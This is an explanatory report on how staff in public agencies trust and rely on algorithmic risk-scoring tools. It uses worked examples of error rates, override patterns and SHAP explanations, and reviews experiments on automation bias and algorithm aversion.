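# Staff trust in algorithmic tools in public agencies: explanations, feedback loops and the right to challenge recommendations

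## How public agencies use algorithmic recommendations

Many public agencies have more people to serve, or more files to check, than their staff can look at closely. Some use a recommendation tool to help decide where staff time goes. The tool is a statistical model or a set of rules that advises a member of staff, who formally makes the decision. The advice is usually about which cases to prioritize. Employment offices use these tools to identify new jobseekers who will need intensive help, benefits offices to find applications that probably contain a mistake, and tax offices to select returns that deserve an audit. The tools need not be sophisticated. *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services* (Körtner and Bonoli, 2021) points out that tools with hand-written rules share many properties, and many problems, with models that learn from data.

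### Three families of tool

Employment services have profiled jobseekers since the early 1990s, sorting them by their risk of long-term unemployment so that caseworkers can concentrate early on those at high risk. In *Time to Question if We Should*, Delobelle, Scott and colleagues describe three ways of doing this: by fixed administrative criteria such as age and education, by a counsellor's judgement (as in Germany and Switzerland), or by a statistical model. The Dutch service adopted a model because it could not afford face-to-face meetings for everyone. It uses the model's estimate of each person's probability of staying unemployed over 12 months to decide whom to see in person.

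A person's high risk of unemployment does not show that any particular programme would help them. Körtner and Bonoli treat the choice of programme as a separate problem, which they call targeting, and its record is poor. A Canadian system often steered most clients towards the same programme, and the service dropped the system. For profiling, which predicts the risk, they cite two favourable evaluations. One found that the American profiling programme shortened the time people spent on unemployment insurance. The other found that people left unemployment sooner when the score rated their prospects higher than their caseworker did. Most other projects published no findings about effects on employment.

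Screening tools assess reports and claims as they come in. The best-known example in child welfare, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores calls that allege abuse or neglect. Michigan uses a tool named MiCARA to check for errors and inconsistencies in applications for SNAP, the American food-aid programme, before staff approve them (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*).

When agencies select cases for audit or inspection, they search among people already in their records. According to the OECD's *AI in Government*, tax administrations use machine learning to score taxpayers' behaviour, detect anomalies and rank cases for review. This use overlaps with screening. Nevada's SNAP tool, for example, assigns risk scores to possible errors across the state's caseload so that workers can start with the most likely ones, which is closer to an audit than to an initial check. The uses differ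 more sharply in their consequences for the person, since a flagged jobseeker is offered help while a flagged taxpayer is investigated.

### The path of one recommendation

In a hypothetical case, a man of 54 loses his warehouse job and registers with an employment agency. The agency has records of his education, occupation and years in his last job. A questionnaire may add his skills and how he is looking for work, and some services add the unemployment rate. The agency uses this information to estimate his outcome with a model that its analysts have already fitted to the files of past jobseekers, relating their characteristics to their known outcomes.

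Analysts have to choose which outcome to predict. Körtner and Bonoli report definitions of long-term unemployment that range from 6 to 26 months, with 12 the most common, while American agencies mostly predict whether a person will exhaust their unemployment insurance. A model's predictions apply only to the outcome it was built to predict.

The model uses the man's file to produce a score, which is the tool's estimate of a risk or need. If his score is 0.42 and the model's estimates are accurate, about 42 of every 100 people with that score will still be out of work after a year. A profile is a combination of characteristics that the tool associates with a higher or lower risk. His might be "over 50, no vocational qualification, warehouse work".

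The agency's managers also set a threshold, say 0.35, and the tool flags every case that scores above it. They often base the threshold on the number of places they have. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyze what happens when an agency ranks groups by need and serves them in order until the budget runs out. Everyone ranked above the group where the budget runs out gets a place, and everyone ranked below it gets none. Within that group, each person's chance is the number of places left divided by the size of the group. With 100 places, 80 people in the top group and 50 in the next, the 80 are certain of a place and each of the 50 has a 40% chance (20/50). If 20 more people join the top group, that chance drops to zero, although nothing about the 50 has changed. So when the threshold is based on capacity, whether the tool flags the warehouse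 worker can depend on who else registered that month.

The flag then reaches a caseworker. It may appear as one piece of information among several, or the software may have filled in "intensive support" as a default that takes effect unless she changes it. She meets the man and learns that a former colleague has promised him a job from next month, which the database has no field for. She leaves him in the ordinary service. This is an override, meaning a departure from the recommendation in one case. A year later the agency records whether he found work, and analysts add his file to the data they use to check the model or build the next one.

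### Why a person stays in charge

The caseworker could depart from the recommendation because she has discretion, the room that law and procedure leave staff to judge a case. The classic account is *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have huge caseloads, ambiguous goals and too few resources, and they have to interpret policy case by case. Lipsky concluded that in important ways they make the policy. For example, a statute may promise support to people "in need", but a member of staff has to decide whether a particular applicant qualifies.

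Managers often bring in an algorithmic tool to reduce the problems that staff discretion can cause, such as two caseworkers treating similar cases differently. Delobelle and colleagues note that one stated aim of the Austrian profiling system was to standardise the distribution of funding and so avoid arbitrariness.

Agencies nonetheless tend to present their tools as support for staff, and there are good reasons to keep a person in the decision. Any file simplifies a person's circumstances, so people in very different situations can end up in the same group. A prediction also doesn't settle who should get the service. The agency could give its places to the people at highest risk or to those who would gain most, and these may be different people; Körtner and Bonoli argue that this is a policy choice. Someone also has to be accountable for the result. Michigan's health department insists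 that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision, whatever MiCARA flags.

Staff who are formally responsible for a decision may not exercise judgement over it. Delobelle and colleagues report that employment staff in Poland accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. Counsellors went along with profiles they knew to be wrong, which suggests that the tool's accuracy alone does not explain the high acceptance rate.

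### An invented agency, and three measures of error

Suppose the warehouse worker's agency registers 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 2,000 will become long-term unemployed if they get only the ordinary service. The tool flags 2,000 people, half of them correctly.

| | Will be long-term unemployed | Will find work sooner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
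| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. Recall is the share of people in need whom the tool finds, also 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. The two figures are equal here only because the agency flags exactly as many people as will need help. False positives are people who were flagged but would have found work anyway. There are 1,000 of them, or 12.5% of the 8,000 people who did not need help. False negatives are the 1,000 people in need whom the tool misses.

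Vendors and agencies sometimes quote accuracy instead, the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly. Here it is 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. But a tool that flagged nobody would also score 80%, since 8,000 people find work without help. It is fairer to compare the tool with random selection. If the agency picked 2,000 people at random, it would expect to find 400 of those in need. The tool finds two and a half times as many, though it is still wrong about half the people it flags.

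Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If the agency raised it until only 1,000 people were flagged, and 600 of those flags were correct, precision would rise to 60% and recall would fall to 30%. The better setting depends on how each error affects people. A false positive in this agency wastes a training place, while in fraud detection it accuses an innocent person. Blake writes that MiDAS, Michigan's earlier system for unemployment fraud, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and that when the state reviewed 22,000 of its fraud determinations, it found no fraud in 93% of them, which is a precision of 7% for the reviewed cases.

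### How common the tools are

Published counts mostly cover "AI" in general, so they are only a rough guide to the use of recommendation tools. Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in PES*, surveyed 32 European public employment services and found that 19, about 60%, use AI. The European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), a summary of the same survey, gives 63% and links the figure to profiling or matching. It looks safer to treat the figure as covering AI in general, because the examples in the full survey include an Austrian careers chatbot and a Spanish virtual-reality program for practising interviews, as well as profiling in Portugal and a Finnish tool, still in development, for assessing how much support a jobseeker needs. The pressures behind adoption are clearer, with 24 of the 32 services reporting limited resources and 23 reporting larger caseloads.

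Tax administrations have gone further in adopting AI. In 2016, 9% of them reported using it, compared with 69% in 2023, when another 24% were introducing it, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). Figures from other samples differ. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation, reports from a survey with Commonwealth tax administrators that 80% had deployed AI or were close to doing so by the end of 2025, and it also cites an OECD inventory that puts current use at 48.5%. Much of the use in tax administration involves picking out cases, as the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) finds the strongest uptake in detecting fraud and evasion.

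In the United States, a change in the law is leading states to adopt screening tools for food aid. Most states whose SNAP payment error rate reaches 6% will eventually have to pay between 5 and 15% of the cost of benefits, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought or built tools in response, and Florida has set aside $4 million for one. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, carried out 17,500 reviews within three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct application, so nobody outside the department can calculate its precision. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, has asked the state for evidence that the system works, especially for complicated applications and those from second-language speakers (Michigan Public, *ACLU of Michigan questions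 use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, 2026).

### Scores and language models

Some of the systems in these counts perform other tasks. Seventeen of the 32 European employment services run AI chatbots, and Germany's is testing AI for document recognition and internal knowledge management. Assistants built on text-generating language models can draft a letter or summarise a file without estimating a risk or comparing anyone with a threshold.

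Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried language models on the case notes of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency suspected that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. The researchers used a model to pick out notes relevant to the goals agreed in each family's service plan, so that a worker could see where a case was progressing or had departed from the plan. This worked well enough to reveal gaps in routine work, but the model failed to detect the trajectories that call for a social worker's trained judgement, where staff would have wanted support.

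The researchers had to label notes by hand to evaluate the model. Evaluators can check a risk score at the end of the year by seeing whether the jobseeker has found work, but no later event shows whether a summary was good. Precision and recall therefore apply to assistants that write summaries only where people first agree on what the right output would have been. A summary can still influence a decision by leaving information out.

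### Whose trust is at stake

Delobelle and colleagues ask whether the "user" of a profiling tool is only the counsellor who operates it, or also the unemployed person, the employment service and the state that commissioned it. This matters for trust because these parties have different information when they encounter the tool.

A caseworker in the invented agency uses the tool one case at a time. Without other information, a jobseeker's flag has an even chance of being right, and she must decide whether what she learns in the interview should outweigh it. Her manager sees the total results. The tool finds 1,000 people where a lottery would find 400, and he may be satisfied with that even if his staff are not. Totals can also make an agency's performance look better than it is. One adviser whom Blake quotes observes that the main SNAP error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly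 turned down, so a state could improve its rate while a family goes without food aid.

The person affected by a decision may be a jobseeker, claimant, parent, taxpayer or applicant. They usually see only what the agency does next, not the score or the totals. Someone wrongly flagged for fraud will find out when the investigation starts. But the 1,000 jobseekers whom the invented tool misses stay in the ordinary service, and unless the agency tells them that it uses scores, they have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

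## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on a tool's recommendation, trust is expecting the recommendation to be right, and trustworthiness is how far the tool deserves that trust. When a caseworker sends a flagged jobseeker to intensive support, the agency's records show that the caseworker followed the tool, but not whether she expected the flag to be right or had no time to think about it. Nobody will know for months whether the flag was right.

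### How each can occur without the others

Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, quotes Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust as the attitude that an automated system will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A caseworker who could look up the right answer would not need to trust the tool, and trust would matter little if its mistakes harmed nobody. In an employment office, those mistakes mostly harm the jobseeker rather than the caseworker who trusts the tool.

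Reliance is what staff do with a recommendation, whether they follow it, override it, or let it shift their own view a little. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool, and Romeo and Conti equate it with the tool's actual capabilities. An agency can judge those capabilities only for the outcome the tool was built to predict.

Staff can rely on a tool without trusting it. The Polish counsellors who accepted profiles they knew to be wrong are an example.

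Staff can also trust a tool without relying on it in the way its designers hoped. The caseworker who leaves the warehouse worker in the ordinary service may think well of the tool but know about the worker's job offer. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, with the aim of shifting effort towards people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers updated their beliefs, so they must have given the predictions some credence. They also changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

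Staff can trust a tool less or more than it deserves. The invented agency's tool performs much better than random selection, but half its flags are wrong. A caseworker who checks three flags has a one in eight chance of finding that all three are wrong, and she may then dismiss the tool. A colleague who has heard that the tool is "80% accurate" may expect four in five flags to be right, and so trust it too much.

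### Calibrated trust

Lee and See argue that trust should match what a system can do. People misuse automation when they rely on it beyond its capability, and they disuse it when distrust keeps them from using a capability that would help. For a recommendation tool, over-reliance means following wrong recommendations and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's reliability for the kind of case at hand.

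Romeo and Conti treat calibration as much the same as appropriate reliance, which they describe as using automation when its information is accurate and not otherwise. That standard is much harder to meet than knowing how often a tool is right. A caseworker who expects half of the invented tool's flags to be right has judged it correctly, but she still doesn't know whether the warehouse worker's flag is one of the right ones. To do better than accepting or rejecting flags blindly, she needs to know which kinds of case the tool handles badly, or something about the man himself.

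According to the research that Romeo and Conti summarize, a system's reliability influences trust more than anything else, and failures, particularly the first, can badly damage trust. People can only adjust their trust in this way if they notice the failures. A pilot may see within seconds that an instrument is wrong, while a caseworker waits a year for the outcome and may never hear of it. Her trust then depends on the few errors she can spot in an interview and on what colleagues and managers tell her.

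### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Suppose two offices, North and South, each receive 2,000 flags from the invented agency's tool, of which 1,000 are right and 1,000 are wrong. Staff in each office override 400 flags. Of those overridden flags, 300 are wrong in North and 200 are wrong in South.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 400 | 400 |
| Agreement with the tool | 80% | 80% |
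| Wrong flags that staff followed | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Right flags that staff overrode | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| People sent to intensive support who need it | 900 of 1,600 (56%) | 800 of 1,600 (50%) |

South's staff do no better than chance. If they had chosen 400 flags to override at random, they would on average have overridden 200 right ones and 200 wrong ones. Their interviews and experience have added nothing to the tool's list, and they have withheld support from 200 people who needed it. North's staff still follow 70% of the wrong flags, but a flag they override is three times as likely to be wrong as right.

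The agreement rate is 80% in both offices, and it would still be 80% if their staff were much better or worse at spotting wrong flags. If an office overrode 400 wrong flags and no right ones, 62.5% of the people left on its list would need help, compared with 37.5% if it overrode 400 right flags and no wrong ones.

Suppose North's manager takes the 400 overrides as a sign of low trust and urges staff to have more faith in the tool. They drop half their overrides, with no better idea than before of which ones to drop. Agreement rises to 90%. Staff now follow 50 more right flags and 150 more wrong ones, and the share of people in intensive support who need it falls from 56% to 53%. The manager might still defend the change if leaving one person without help is more than three times as bad as giving one place to someone who doesn't need it. In a fraud unit, the same change would open 150 more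 investigations of innocent people to catch 50 more offenders. "More trust" is the wrong target for a tool that makes errors, because it leads staff to accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones, and they may have had good reasons for the overrides they gave up.

Calibrated trust could improve decisions even if staff knew nothing about individual jobseekers. Say that half of the 2,000 flags concern people with long employment records, and 70% of those flags are right. The other half concern people with thin files, such as recent immigrants, and only 30% of those are right. Overall, half the flags are still right. An office that trusted the tool less on thin files, and overrode 400 of those flags at random, would on average reject 280 wrong flags and 120 right ones. That is nearly as good as North's result. (It would also mean turning away 120 people with thin files who needed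 help, so an agency that discovered such a pattern would do better to repair the model or gather more information about them.)

A survey of trust would not distinguish the two offices either, because staff in North and South could give the same average answer. To tell whether reliance is sound, an agency has to compare decisions with what later happened, both where staff followed the tool and where they overrode it. Researchers often don't make this comparison. *(De)Noise* (2024), a study of inconsistency between decision-makers, notes that most research measures how likely people are to take a machine's advice, and some also measures the quality of their decisions. Few studies had tested whether advice makes different people decide more consistently, which is often why a manager bought the tool.

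Where nobody can establish the right decision, researchers can still measure how much a score influences people. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, measures whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. An agency could use this measure without waiting a year for outcomes. It would reveal an office that ignores the tool completely, but it would not distinguish North from South, since a strong influence may make decisions better or worse.

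### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement, even when better information contradicts it. Romeo and Conti describe two kinds of error it causes. People commit an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other information, as a caseworker would if she enrolled the warehouse worker after he told her about his new job. They commit an error of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the invented agency, one in eight of the 8,000 unflagged jobseekers will need help, and a caseworker who treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear will miss them. North's and South's override figures leave out errors of omission because they count only flags.

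Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews found automation bias to be more likely when people are cognitively overloaded, short of time or unable to check the system's output easily. Experience may reduce the bias without removing it. Greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. If an agency improves its model, staff could therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. These reviews establish that automation bias occurs and suggest when, but they are a poor guide to how common it is in public offices. Much of the evidence comes from fields such as aviation and health care, and Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance.

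Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. In early experiments, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperformed the human alternative. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates two possible motives. A caseworker may believe the algorithm is worse at the task than a person, or she may dislike taking advice from an algorithm however good it is. Evidence about the tool's accuracy could correct that belief, but it gives her no particular reason to stop disliking the source of the advice.

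*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes eight experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore in which lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included judging a visual stimulus and forecasting the popularity of songs. The researchers also compared 301 lay people with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm, but they heavily discounted all advice, so confidence in their own judgement may explain their behaviour better than a dislike of algorithms. Caseworkers are also professionals, so results from lay volunteers may overstate how readily caseworkers would take advice.

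Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and discounting advice that does not. A caseworker may have no general leaning for or against a tool but believe that older manual workers rarely find new jobs. She may then accept the tool's flag on an older warehouse worker without a second look and question an identical score for a young graduate.

All these tendencies can lead to the same decision in a single case, so researchers need comparisons to tell them apart. To detect aversion, they give people identical advice and vary whether they say it came from a machine or a human. To detect selective adherence, they vary whether the advice fits the person's beliefs.

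None of these comparisons shows by itself whether the resulting decisions are good. A caseworker who rejects a wrong flag because she dislikes computers has still made the correct decision. Likewise, if staff override the flags that surprise them, the quality of their decisions depends on how accurate their expectations are. The results will resemble North's if those expectations come from real knowledge of the local labour market, and South's if they are stereotypes with no bearing on who finds work.

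### An experiment with Dutch police officers

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether frontline staff show automation bias or prefer advice that confirms their judgement. They built a mock tool modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing to predict offenders' escape routes. Officers read short written cases about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, they had to help fence off the area by choosing between two locations, and the tool recommended one of them.

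The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location they would find natural. The officers said that cash machine robbers almost always escape in fast cars by the motorway, so a location near the motorway agreed with professional judgement and the other location did not. For each vignette, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive advice that agreed or disagreed with that judgement, with or without an explanation. The explanation for the motorway location was that robbers often flee that way, and the explanation for the other location was that suspects could then not escape into the neighbouring town.

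About 400 officers received the survey in 2021, and 124 completed at least one vignette, giving 294 responses. Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7, answering questions such as whether the tool had used all relevant information. Selten and colleagues call this "perceived trustworthiness", but the ratings measure the officers' trust, not the quality of the tool.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
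|---|---|---|
| Advice against professional judgement | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |
| Advice in line with professional judgement | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it agreed with their professional judgement (p = 0.003). Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following a recommendation, although the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 62%.

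The ratings in Selten and colleagues' study support a weaker claim than their conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Even advice that went against professional judgement scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The largest gap in the table is between the two groups without explanations. Of these, the group whose advice agreed with their judgement also had higher general trust in technology. The researchers think the difference in general trust was too small to matter much and that the advice itself may have caused it. The gap between the two groups with explanations is about a quarter of a point.

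The explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust (p = 0.33), but this result does not rule out an effect. The interval around the estimate includes an increase of 0.4 points, as large as the effect of agreement, and the researchers accept that a bigger sample might detect a small effect. They also tested only one kind of explanation, a short reason for the particular recommendation.

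The researchers call the pattern confirmation bias, but their design cannot separate bias from well-founded experience. They recorded whether officers chose the recommended location but had no correct location to compare it with. If cash-machine robbers do flee by the motorway, an officer who doubts advice to go elsewhere is using evidence sensibly, and North's staff would do the same. The study also included a group that received no recommendation, which might have shown where officers go unaided, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

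Under either reading, officers who weigh advice against their own judgement can catch some of a tool's mistakes, but they will probably miss those that match their own prejudices. If an agency removes bias from a tool, the tool's recommendations will sometimes contradict what biased staff believe, and staff are inclined to discount those recommendations.

### Stereotypes and predictions about teachers

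Selten and colleagues followed up what they describe as a first experimental test of automation bias in frontline public decisions, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022). Participants in that research saw a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside contradicting evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded they had no evidence of automation bias.

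In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc obtained the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence occurred with the human expert's advice as much as with the algorithm's. They later ran a third experiment, with civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. They again found no automation bias, but this time they also found no selective adherence. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

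The absence of automation bias here means only that people deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. They could still have followed wrong advice from both. If participants had followed a mistaken prediction 70% of the time whoever made it, this comparison would have shown no automation bias, but an agency using the prediction would still have had a serious over-reliance problem.

No direct replication of the teacher experiments seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent test is *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. It measures over-reliance (following incorrect advice), which it calls "automation bias", and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), which it calls "algorithm aversion". The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the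 cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice.

Whatever in the cadets' training or selection made them less likely to follow bad advice (over-reliance) did little to stop them rejecting good advice (under-reliance). Agencies that train staff to be critical of a tool might see the same result, but they would notice it only if they counted the two errors separately. Cadets differ greatly from benefits officers, so the finding needs to be tested in an agency.

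### From vignettes to daily work

The experiments with police officers and teachers' evaluations assigned advice at random, so researchers can attribute differences in people's responses to the advice itself. But participants read short cases with nobody waiting to be served, and a wrong answer affects no one. They also have all the relevant information on the page, whereas a caseworker may need to make three phone calls to check a flag, and the difficulty of checking is one of the main conditions for automation bias.

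Participants in vignette studies are also using the tool for the first time. Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long used highly reliable systems. An officer who has followed a tool's good advice for two years may check that advice less than an officer who has seen three examples from a mock tool. A vignette study could therefore find little automation bias in a profession that will later develop it.

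Vignette participants also usually decide alone. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of discussions between child welfare workers in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. An experiment that shows each participant a single recommendation without a score cannot detect this pattern. Organisational rules matter too. Case studies cited by Selten and colleagues found that Dutch police treated a predictive system as a "helping hand", while German officers using a similar system could not depart from its recommendations as easily.

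In *From satisficing to artificing* (2021), Snow interviewed frontline staff about how they used algorithmic tools at work. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the second most common response, and deferring to it was rare. Staff may underreport deference, though, because they may not notice it and few professionals would be eager to admit it.

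Evidence from records is mixed. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare outcomes as agencies adopted predictive screening. The number of investigations did not rise, and the share in which investigators confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper attributes this to staff under time pressure, who default to the recommendation and shift from analysing cases to verifying the tool's output and handling exceptions. The data do not show how workers reached their decisions, so deference is one interpretation of the decline.

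*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a randomised trial with 4,681 observations, in which only some child protection decisions had algorithmic support. Workers with access to the tool directed investigations towards children at greater risk of harm without mechanically following its predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Because the trial measured injuries as well as agreement with the tool, it could show that this kind of reliance helped children.

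## What staff need to understand, and what explanations do

A caseworker needs to know what a score means and where it tends to go wrong to tell the tool's wrong recommendations from its right ones. On-screen explanations, which agencies and researchers often hope will supply this knowledge, have added little to the accuracy of people's decisions in experiments, and in one employment service they made some decisions worse.

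### What a caseworker has to know about a score

*Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes OTT, a tool that Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used since 2020, and reports what its users think of it. OTT combines many decision trees to estimate the probability that a newly unemployed person will find a job within 180 days, and the probability that they will become unemployed again. A consultant has to know which outcome and which period a score refers to, because someone may be unlikely to find work within six months but quite likely to find it within twelve. The period is easy to get wrong, and the paper itself gives it as 180 days in one place and a year in another.

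She also has to know what data went into the score and how old they are. OTT makes its forecast when a person has been unemployed for 35 days, using 60 attributes and indicators, such as education, language skills, region and whether they have a driving licence. If a jobseeker passed her driving test last week, her record may be out of date. The model may be out of date too, because its developers fitted it to the previous five years of register data and the labour market may have changed since.

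Gaps in the data matter even more, because that is where a caseworker's own knowledge is most useful. OTT's users complained that information from the employer register was missing and that they could not add what they knew about a client. In the invented agency, the warehouse worker's promised job is not in his file, so it is a good reason to depart from the score. But the score already reflects his age, so if the caseworker also lowers her opinion of his chances because he is 54, she counts his age twice.

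An overall error rate is a poor guide to a single case if the tool is more accurate for some people than for others. If flags are wrong more often for people with little data on file, such as recent immigrants, a caseworker who knows only the average will trust those flags too much and flags on established workers too little.

Lastly, she has to know that she cannot infer from the warehouse worker's score of 0.42 why he in particular might stay unemployed, or whether a training course would help him. Staff can easily forget this when the software puts the score next to the menu of services. Estonian case managers, for example, use OTT when they decide which measures might help a client, such as language training or a driving licence.

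### Local and global explanations

A global explanation describes how the tool works in general, including what it predicts, which inputs matter most, and which records its developers used. A local explanation describes why one case got its score. Much of what a caseworker needs to know is the same for every jobseeker, so a global explanation can cover it in a training session or on a page of notes. However, no description of the model's inputs will reveal the error rate for cases like the present one, which the agency must calculate by comparing past scores with outcomes.

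Local explanations have narrower uses. If the screen lists "no driving licence" among the reasons for a low chance of work, and the jobseeker has one, the caseworker has found a mistake in the record. She can also check whether something she has just learned already counts towards the score. But the list contains only what the model used, so it does not show her what information is missing from the data.

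OTT's users asked both how the tool works and why a particular client had a low probability of finding a job. They also asked how a client could improve the prediction, which is harder to answer honestly because a change that raises the predicted probability may not improve the client's real prospects.

### How SHAP divides a score among its inputs

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is one of the most popular methods for producing local explanations. It divides the difference between a person's score and the average score among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*).

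Suppose the invented agency's model had only two inputs, age and qualifications. The average score is 0.20, because 2,000 of the 10,000 jobseekers become long-term unemployed. The warehouse worker, who is 54 and has no vocational qualification, scores 0.42. That is 0.22 above the average, and this difference has to be divided between the two inputs. The first step is to work out what the model would predict for him from only part of his file.

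| Inputs used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.20 |
| Age only | 0.30 |
| Qualifications only | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.42 |

His age adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.20 to 0.30) and 0.18 if it comes after his lack of a qualification (from 0.24 to 0.42). SHAP takes the average, 0.14. His lack of a qualification adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes second, an average of 0.08. The two contributions add up to 0.22, the difference between his score and the average score. A model with more inputs has more possible orders, and SHAP averages over all of them, but the contributions still add up to this difference.

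The screen might then show "age: +0.14; no vocational qualification: +0.08". A caseworker could easily conclude that a qualification would cut the man's risk by eight percentage points, but the calculation does not support this. Unqualified jobseekers may stay unemployed longer because many are in poor health or live where jobs are scarce, and a certificate would change neither. Wan and colleagues warn that if an explanation lists "over 56" as a reason for a high risk, it explains the model's output, but people will tend to read it as explaining the labour market.

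*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the same researchers built for an employment service. The model tended to predict long-term unemployment for people who received a social integration subsidy, and a lower risk for people who had had a subsidy suspended more often. If the agency mistook these associations for causes, it would withdraw subsidies to help people find work.

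An input's contribution also depends on which other inputs the model has. Suppose the agency adds the warehouse worker's year of birth, which contains the same information as his age. His score stays at 0.42, but age and year of birth now share the credit, with about 0.063 each, and "no vocational qualification" rises to 0.093, the top of the list. Wan and colleagues point out that a protected characteristic can drop down the list in the same way when the model includes several inputs that depend on it. Someone checking the explanations for discrimination could then miss it.

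The comparison with the average can also confuse people. A caseworker is more likely to compare the man with other 54-year-olds, or with the client she saw before him. If she compares him with other 54-year-olds, his age explains none of the difference between his score and theirs.

### The Portuguese field experiment

The same researchers tested SHAP in an EU country's public employment service between October 2019 and June 2020. They do not name the country, but the counsellors' screens were in Portuguese. The service requires counsellors to assess each new jobseeker's risk of being involuntarily unemployed for a year or more. The researchers' model used 95 inputs to rate this risk as low, medium or high.

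They randomly assigned six job centres to two groups. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw the model's rating and score. In the other three, 79 counsellors also saw six factors selected by SHAP. A high rating came with the six factors that had raised the risk most, a low rating with the six that had lowered it most, and a medium rating with three of each. The counsellor then kept the rating or replaced it with her own, and stated her confidence in the final assessment on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had remained unemployed.

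In the 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues expected counsellors to be more confident when an explanation fitted what they already believed. They could not observe beliefs directly, so they identified the seven characteristics that best accounted for counsellors' final ratings, including the person's age, receipt of the subsidy and whether their last contract had simply ended. They then compared cases in which at least four of SHAP's six factors were on this list with cases in which none were. The table below shows the average levels of confidence from their regression. For the centres without explanations, the columns refer to the factors that SHAP would have displayed.

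| | None of the factors matched | Four or more matched |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors saw no explanation | 3.88 | 3.73 |
| Counsellors saw the explanation | 3.63 | 3.77 |

Counsellors who saw explanations were more confident in matching cases than in cases without a match, while those who saw none were less confident in matching cases. The relative gain was 0.28 points, which Wan and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. But most of the gain comes from the cases without a match, where seeing an explanation lowered confidence by a quarter of a point. In matching cases, counsellors who saw an explanation were about as confident as those who saw none (3.77 against 3.73). The gain also depends on comparing extreme cases, and falls to 0.03 points if the comparison group includes cases with one or two matching factors.

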